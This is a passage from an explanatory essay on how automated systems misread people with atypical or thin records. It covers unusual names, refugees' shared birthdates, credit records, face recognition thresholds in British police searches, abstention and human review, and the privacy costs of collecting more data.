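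Automated systems also misread some people because of their names. *These unlucky people have names that break computers*, a 2016 BBC article, describes Jennifer Null, whose surname is also the word that many databases use for an empty field. Some websites told her that she had left the surname blank, although she had filled it in. The article also describes Janice Keihanaikukauakahihuliheekahaunaele, whose surname was too long for a Hawaiian driving licence. Her licence omitted her first name and the end of her surname until the state made more room in 2013.

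People with only one name have a similar problem. American visas put "FNU", for "first name unknown", in the given-name field, and some immigrants have found that other institutions then record FNU as their actual first name. A lender that later searches for them under the name they use may find no file. The problem is more common among people from countries where single names are usual, such as Indonesia and Afghanistan, so the atypical record is clearly linked to national origin. The design of the form creates that link, though, and individual stories don't show how many searches fail.

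### Interview and survey studies

Researchers can ask people about failures that never led to a complaint. *Computer Security and Privacy for Refugees in the United States* (Simko and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with case managers and teachers and on focus groups with refugees. It describes security checks that ask for a date of birth, although many refugees' papers list 1 January as the birth date because nobody knew the real one.

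Suppose a database holds 200 people with the same name, whose birth years are spread evenly over 40 years. If their birthdays are spread through the year, only one or two pairs will share a full date of birth. If all 200 have 1 January on their papers, about 500 pairs will. A program that links records by name and date of birth could then merge strangers' files, even if every refugee has an extensive record.

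Survivors of abuse can have another kind of false entry in their credit records. Adams, Littwin and Javorka (2020) surveyed 1,823 women who had called an American domestic violence hotline. About half reported that a partner had taken on debt in their name through fraud or pressure, and nearly half said that a partner had damaged their credit. In credit scoring, a missed payment counts as the borrower's own conduct, much as the addiction score counted prescriptions for a woman's dogs as her own. The large sample is much stronger evidence than a few anecdotes, but women who call a hotline are not typical of all survivors. The researchers did not test how wrong the women's credit scores were.

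In *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people about software that infers gender from appearance. Most opposed it and doubted that software could determine someone's gender from the outside. The study explains why a wrong label can be hurtful and why a lower error rate might not satisfy the people being labelled. It did not measure how often such software mislabels transgender people.

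ProPublica's *When Transgender Travelers Walk Into Scanners, Invasive Searches Sometimes Wait on the Other Side* (2019) describes how body scanners at American airports misread some transgender travellers. An officer pressed a button for male or female, and the scanner compared the traveller with a standard for that sex. Some transgender travellers set off the alarm because part of their body did not fit either setting, and they then had to be searched. The accounts explain the false alarms well because the mechanism is simple, but people who had a bad experience were probably more likely to reply to the reporters.

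Lea and colleagues (2023) avoided part of this problem by following a survey with a test. In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, 61 people who stutter reported that voice assistants often cut them off or misunderstood them. The researchers then recorded speech from 91 people who stutter and found that a commercial recognition system had a word error rate of about 25% on the recordings. This measurement covers only volunteers willing to be recorded.

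### A wheelchair moving backwards

One of the best-known stories about people misread by machines comes from *Start Your Machine Learning Engines and Race to the Edge!* (Treviranus, 2017), an article for transport engineers. Jutta Treviranus describes a friend, Adam, who has cerebral palsy and pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet. He travels faster than most pedestrians, and his path can look erratic. Passers-by sometimes think he is in trouble, grab the chair and push him back onto the pavement. Treviranus predicted that automated vehicles would be no better at interpreting his movements.

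Later versions describe a test. In *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022), a researcher gives a driving model images of a friend who moves this way. The model does not recognise the friend as a person and indicates that the vehicle should continue through the crossing. *Disability as an AI Outlier* (1Cademy, 2023), a set of online notes, adds that newer models trained on wheelchair users chose to run the friend over with "greater confidence".

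No car hit or nearly hit anybody in these accounts. The test checked how a model responded to images, and Moura calls it anecdotal evidence. The retellings don't include the model's name, the number of trials, or the most useful comparison, which would be the same model's response to someone moving forwards in a wheelchair. If the model failed on both, the direction of travel would not be the cause.

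The story is still plausible. Suppose Adam is at the kerb with his back to the road, moving backwards into it at 1.5 metres a second. A model that has learned that wheelchairs move forwards will predict that he is heading away from the road at that speed, and after two seconds its prediction will be wrong by six metres. Training it on thousands more people who move forwards could increase its confidence in the wrong prediction. The high detection scores for wheelchair users in Liu and colleagues' tests are consistent with this, because finding a wheelchair in a picture is easier than predicting where it will go.

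A better-documented incident involved a delivery robot. According to a letter to the City of Toronto, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student in Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, tried to leave the road by a kerb ramp and found a robot blocking it. She was still in the road when the traffic light turned green. The robot may have detected her correctly but not been instructed to clear the ramp, in which case better recognition of wheelchair users would not have helped her.

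## What happens when the data, the threshold or the reviewer is changed

If an accuracy gap narrows when developers change one part of a system, that part is a likely cause. For example, when researchers retrained skin-cancer programs on more varied photographs, the gap between light and dark skin closed, which suggests that the original training data caused it. But a change can also offset a cause without removing it, just as glasses correct poor sight that wasn't caused by a lack of glasses.

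### More information about the person

A lender that knows little about an applicant can ask for their bank records, which show wages, rent and how often the balance runs out, even if the applicant has never borrowed. For *The Use of Cash-Flow Data in Underwriting Credit* (2019), the American research group FinRegLab analysed data from six lenders that used such records. Alone, these records generally predicted repayment about as well as traditional credit scores, and to a similar degree across demographic groups. Someone with little credit history can therefore have finances that are well documented elsewhere. The lenders could observe repayment only for people they had approved, so the result may not hold for everyone they refused.

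Extra data can help people with thin credit files without narrowing the gap between demographic groups. In 2019 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published results supplied by Upstart, an online lender that adds education and work history to credit data. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one. The increase was 32% for people under 25, who tend to have short credit histories, and between 23% and 29% for every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. If a traditional model approved 40% of one group and 20% of another, a 27% increase for both would raise the rates to about 51% and 25%, widening the gap from 20 to about 25 percentage points.

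Bank records also leave out people without bank accounts. In a 2023 survey by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US banking regulator, about 4% of households had no account. The share was about 11% among Black households and 2% among white households. A lender that relied on bank records alone could therefore widen the racial gap in access to credit.

Another approach is to gather extra data only on the group that a model wrongly refuses more often. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, calls this "affirmative information". In her model, the lender's data are equally informative about two groups, but one group has a lower average ability to repay. The lender's estimates pull everyone towards their group's average, even if the lender never learns who belongs to which group, because income and debts reflect the difference between them:

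expected score = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × true ability

Here γ is the share of the variation in ability that the lender's data explain. In Reich's example, the two groups' average abilities are 0 and −1, and γ is 0.5 for both. An applicant with a true ability of 1 can expect a score of 0.5 in the first group and 0 in the second. If the lender gathers enough data on the second group to raise its γ to 0.8, the expected score for such an applicant in that group rises to 0.6.

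Suppose the lender approves scores above 1, and anyone with an ability above 0 would repay. By a calculation from Reich's settings, the lender approves 29% of the applicants who would repay in the first group and 9% in the second. The extra data raise the second group's rate to 23%. As with the glasses, more data close most of the gap even though missing data did not cause it, since both groups' files were equally informative at the start.

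Reich tested the idea on an American household survey, predicting who would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. About 93% of people with some education beyond high school said they had paid, compared with 89% of the rest. The basic model used only assets, debts and income. For less-educated people, she then added details such as food security, family structure and use of social programmes, which reduced the average squared error from 0.098 to 0.092.

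At many cut-offs, that small improvement raised the share of creditworthy less-educated people who would get a loan. Lowering the cut-off for that group raised that share more at first. But when the simulated lender adjusted its cut-offs to protect its profits, the extra data gave better results for both groups in nearly every case. The exception was a lender that approves almost everyone, because more precise scores can push some weak applicants below a low cut-off. Blattner and Nelson's simulation had a similar result, in which equal precision helped minority applicants far more than low-income ones.

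Reich acknowledges that gathering the data costs money. Applicants would also have to answer intrusive questions. The data might be less useful in practice, because loan applicants would have a strong reason to hide that they sometimes run out of food, while survey respondents have little.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used far more detailed records for a different task. An AI program interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. They then divided the model's accuracy by how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. The model scored 0.85 with the interviews and 0.71 with only demographic labels.

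The accuracy gap between political groups fell from about 12 percentage points with labels to 8 with interviews, and the gap between racial groups fell from 3.3 to 2.1. This fits the signal model, in which a person's group matters less when the record contains more information. But most of each gap remained. Predicting opinions from a long conversation is easier than predicting whether someone will lose their job. People who agree to a two-hour interview are also unlikely to be those with the fewest records.

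### More pictures of the group

After *Gender Shades*, companies had a strong incentive to improve their programs that guess gender from a photograph. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on programs from the three companies in the first audit and two others. The table shows error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit, 2017 | Second audit, 2018 |
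|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

Such a rapid improvement shows that these women's faces were not inherently hard to classify. The poor results for Amazon and Kairos suggest that publicity, not just general technical progress, prompted the other companies to act. The audit cannot show how much of the improvement came from better data, because Microsoft said it had both expanded its training data and improved its classifier. Both audits also used the same photographs, so companies could have tuned their programs to them.

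In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020), Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer trained 42 networks on seven different mixes of men's and women's photographs. Training on the same number of photographs of each sex did not make the networks equally accurate for men and women. The accuracy gap was smallest when the training data contained more men than women, although that mix did not give the highest accuracy for either sex.

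Gwilliam and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, similarly found for race that networks trained only on African faces had smaller gaps than networks trained on a balanced set. So unequal numbers of photographs per group cannot fully explain the gaps. Training data may still matter a great deal, because groups with equal numbers of photographs can differ in other ways, as they did in face size in BUPT-Balancedface.

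### A higher threshold for police searches

A higher threshold requires no new data, and British police chiefs briefly tried one on the Police National Database. The Home Office saw the National Physical Laboratory's first findings of possible bias in March 2024, according to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister, Sarah Jones. Police documents described by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced it. They restored the old setting a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

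The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test puts the number of searches at around 25,000 a month. At that rate, the higher threshold would have cut the number of searches returning a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500 a month. The documents, as reported, do not show how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 eliminated false positives and lost only about 7% of the true matches. If the same had been true of real searches, then of the 56 in every 100 that returned a match at the lower threshold, 41 would have returned only wrong faces. But correct matches can score poorly when the picture comes from a security camera, so the higher threshold probably lost a larger share of true matches in real searches than in the laboratory.

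Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the database for the National Police Chiefs' Council, defended the reversal in comments published by DESIblitz. She said it was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm, and that reissued training and guidance would guard against the bias. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of London's police face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

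Low and high thresholds harm different people. A low threshold puts more innocent people in the database under suspicion, and in the laboratory these were disproportionately women and people from ethnic minorities. With a high threshold, police miss more offenders, which harms victims of crime. Raising the threshold to 0.9 also replaced one gap with another, because the software then missed more true matches for Black volunteers than for white or Asian ones. Changing the threshold therefore did not remove the underlying difference in how the software scored faces.

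The Home Office and police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. But the Home Office has said that when the database contains a true match, the operational setting finds it in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory, thresholds of about 0.8 or lower gave that rate. Jones told Parliament in March 2026 that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches.

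Outsiders had little chance to challenge that balance. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, about 20 months after the Home Office received the first findings. It called this "disappointing" and asked the Home Office for urgent clarity. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published in November, proposed an independent body that could monitor police use of face recognition and enforce standards. Such a body could require police to disclose the threshold and test the effect of changing it.

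New software may remove much of the conflict. The laboratory tested a replacement from Idemia on a similar but not identical set of photographs. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the new software found every true match and produced no false positives in any group, across a range of thresholds. This is strong evidence that the photographs contained enough information to tell the volunteers apart, and that the older software failed to use it.

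The Home Office's Cognitec software dates from 2020. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the company's later submissions to NIST improved. Between 2018 and 2024, the false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% to 0.5%. Some of the British gap may therefore have lasted only because the Home Office had not updated its software.

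A system that produces no false positives in a test may still produce some in use. The Cognitec test included roughly 600 false-match searches for Black women. If the Idemia test had a similar number, it could have produced no false positives even with an actual rate of up to about 0.5%. The national database has about 19 million images, about 100 times as many as the one in the Cognitec test. The Home Office says it will use the test results and other evidence to choose the new system's settings. As of March 2026, police had not yet tried the system in real investigations.

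### Declining to decide

Developers can have software decide only the cases it can predict with high confidence and pass the rest to a person, instead of using one threshold for everybody. This approach, called abstention, seems well suited to thin records, which leave more doubt about a person than full ones. If two applicants had the same low score, a lender could let the software reject the one with a full file and have an employee review the one with a thin file.

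Letting a model abstain on the cases it is least confident about can nevertheless widen accuracy gaps. Erik Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) tested this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Abstention usually raised average accuracy, but it helped some groups less than others and lowered accuracy for some. One dataset consisted of chest X-rays, in which a model can learn to treat a tube or other medical device as a sign of fluid around the lungs. It may then confidently miss fluid in a patient who has no device.

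The table below uses invented numbers to show how this can happen with 100 ill patients in each group. The program sets aside the cases it is least confident about.

| Patients | Correct among all 100 | Set aside | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a device | 90 (90%) | 20 | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Without a device | 40 (40%) | 40 | 21 of 60 (35%) |

The accuracy gap grows from 50 to 60 percentage points. Among patients without a device, the program was correct for 19 of the 40 it set aside, a higher share than among those it kept. Erik Jones and colleagues prove that this pattern is expected under certain assumptions about how confidence varies within a group. Under those assumptions, setting cases aside (abstention) raises a group's accuracy if the model starts out right more than half the time, and lowers it if the model starts out wrong more than half the time. When the researchers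 trained models to start with similar accuracy for all groups, abstention helped every group.

The result also helps to distinguish people with thin files from people with atypical records. Software can set a thin file aside if it detects how little information is there, but it can give a confident wrong answer about someone with an atypical record, as may have happened to the woman whose record included her dogs' prescriptions. If errors remain after developers remove the uncertain cases, a shortage of data is probably not the main cause.

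Abstention still reduces the number of wrong automated answers, in the example from 60 to 39 among patients without a device and from 10 to 4 among patients with one. If a radiologist reads the X-rays that were set aside correctly the same afternoon, patients without a device gain the most. If those X-rays wait three weeks, the delay affects twice as many patients without a device as with one.

For a family claiming benefits, a wait of a few weeks can mean missing the rent. The agency could avoid this by paying the claim while an employee checks it. A lender can't easily do the same, because a loan is hard to take back. But the lender could at least measure how long people with little credit history wait and how many give up before anyone looks at their application.

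### Whether people catch the software's mistakes

Abstention and a low threshold both depend on people to correct the software. The police chiefs' defence of the old threshold assumes that officers will notice when the software returns the wrong face. The National Physical Laboratory did not test officers' checks, and experiments on similar tasks give reason to doubt that assumption.

In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues tested Australian passport officers on whether a photograph showed the person in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone else. They did no better than students on a related test, and experienced officers were no more accurate than newer ones.

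People do worse still when software has chosen the faces. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave people lists of similar faces that a program had picked from a large passport database. Participants made errors in more than half of the cases involving adults. Passport staff who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate. The task is hard because the program has already removed the faces that are easy to rule out. The Federation of American Scientists argues that human review is not enough, since the software is often more accurate than people and tends to fail on difficult cases.

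Knowing the software's answer also influences reviewers. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked more than 300 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some volunteers first saw a "same" or "different" label attributed to a computer or another person. The labels shifted their ratings towards that answer but did not change how well they could tell matching pairs from different ones. A reviewer who knows the computer has proposed a match is therefore more likely to accept it, whether it is right or wrong.

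People also recognise faces from their own racial group more accurately than faces from other groups, which psychologists call the other-race effect. In their review *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces*, Meissner and Brigham (2001) found that people were about 1.56 times as likely to falsely recognise an unfamiliar face from another race as one from their own. Megreya, White and Burton (2011) also found the effect when British and Egyptian volunteers compared faces without having to remember them.

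Human review can reduce errors for everyone while making them less evenly spread between groups. Suppose the software proposes a wrong person in 1% of searches for white faces and 5% for Black faces, and a mostly white team of reviewers accepts 20% of the wrong white faces and 30% of the wrong Black ones. After review, 0.2% of searches for white faces and 1.5% for Black faces produce a wrong lead. The difference falls from 4 percentage points to 1.3, but the error rate for Black faces goes from 5 times the rate for white faces to 7.5 times. Real rates may be better or worse. In medicine, software suggestions similarly made primary-care doctors more accurate but widened the gap in their accuracy between light and dark skin.

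British police do not always carry out the checks meant to protect people. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) summarises a report in which police inspectors found that some investigators did not know a result was only a lead to investigate further before acting on it. Some users searched with pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors found only a few cases in which relying too heavily on a match led to inappropriate action, though forces' records were incomplete.

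A check by an officer can also protect the police from criticism even when it fails to help the suspect. In the case described by Liberty Investigates, the force conceded possible software bias but concluded that it had not racially profiled the arrested man, because officers had assessed the images themselves before the arrest.

Legal rights to human review have a similar weakness. Data protection law in Britain and the European Union gives people safeguards, including review by a person, when software alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. A police search generally falls outside these rules because an officer looks at the result. The EU's top court closed part of this loophole in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Review helps most when the applicant can supply information the software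 lacked, such as a payslip or bank statement, and much less when the reviewer sees the same thin file and score.

Better-designed review can improve accuracy. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips and colleagues found that combining one specialist's judgement with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining two specialists'. The specialist and the algorithm judged the faces separately, so one could offset the other's mistakes. Police could copy this by having a trained examiner assess a face before seeing the software's score. They would still need independent evidence before an arrest.

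### Who has to supply the data

Most of these remedies require collecting more information, often about people who have good reasons not to share it. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) argue in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that collecting data on race, gender or sexuality to make systems fairer can do harm. An organisation may leak the data, put people in the wrong category or use the information for something they never agreed to. The search for fairness can also be used to justify more surveillance of whole communities.

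In 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors collecting face scans for Google had targeted homeless people and people with dark skin, offering them $5 gift cards. Some contractors said their managers had told them to hide that they were recording faces. The scans were meant to make face recognition on Google's phones work better for people with darker skin. The people asked to provide them had little money, and some probably could not have afforded the phone. Google suspended the project after the reports.

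Missing data harm people too. Andrus and Villeneuve themselves note that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many American states and local authorities failed to record patients' race, which hid how badly the disease was affecting Black, Indigenous and Latino communities. Someone refused a loan because their credit file is thin also gains little from the lender's lack of information. If data collection stopped altogether, people who already have long records would keep their advantage.

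The objection is strongest when an institution can use the data against the person who supplied it. An applicant who shows a lender three months of bank statements may get a loan, though the choice is hardly free if the lender would otherwise refuse. The applicant has more control if the lender must delete the statements after deciding. A person whose face goes into a police database gets no such benefit and no similar promise of deletion, and police may repeat the search for years.

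Finding a gap also requires much less data than fixing one. The National Physical Laboratory found large differences in false positives using pictures of 401 volunteers, who had all consented to their use. Auditors could recruit similar samples of people with thin credit files or facial differences and record their demographic group with their consent, without using anyone else's data. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that people have more control when they are asked to describe themselves than when someone guesses their group from a name or photograph, although many may refuse to answer.

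In some cases, keeping less data would protect people better. If police deleted the custody photographs they should not have kept, anyone with no other picture in the database would no longer be at risk of a false match, whatever the threshold and however carefully officers check the results.
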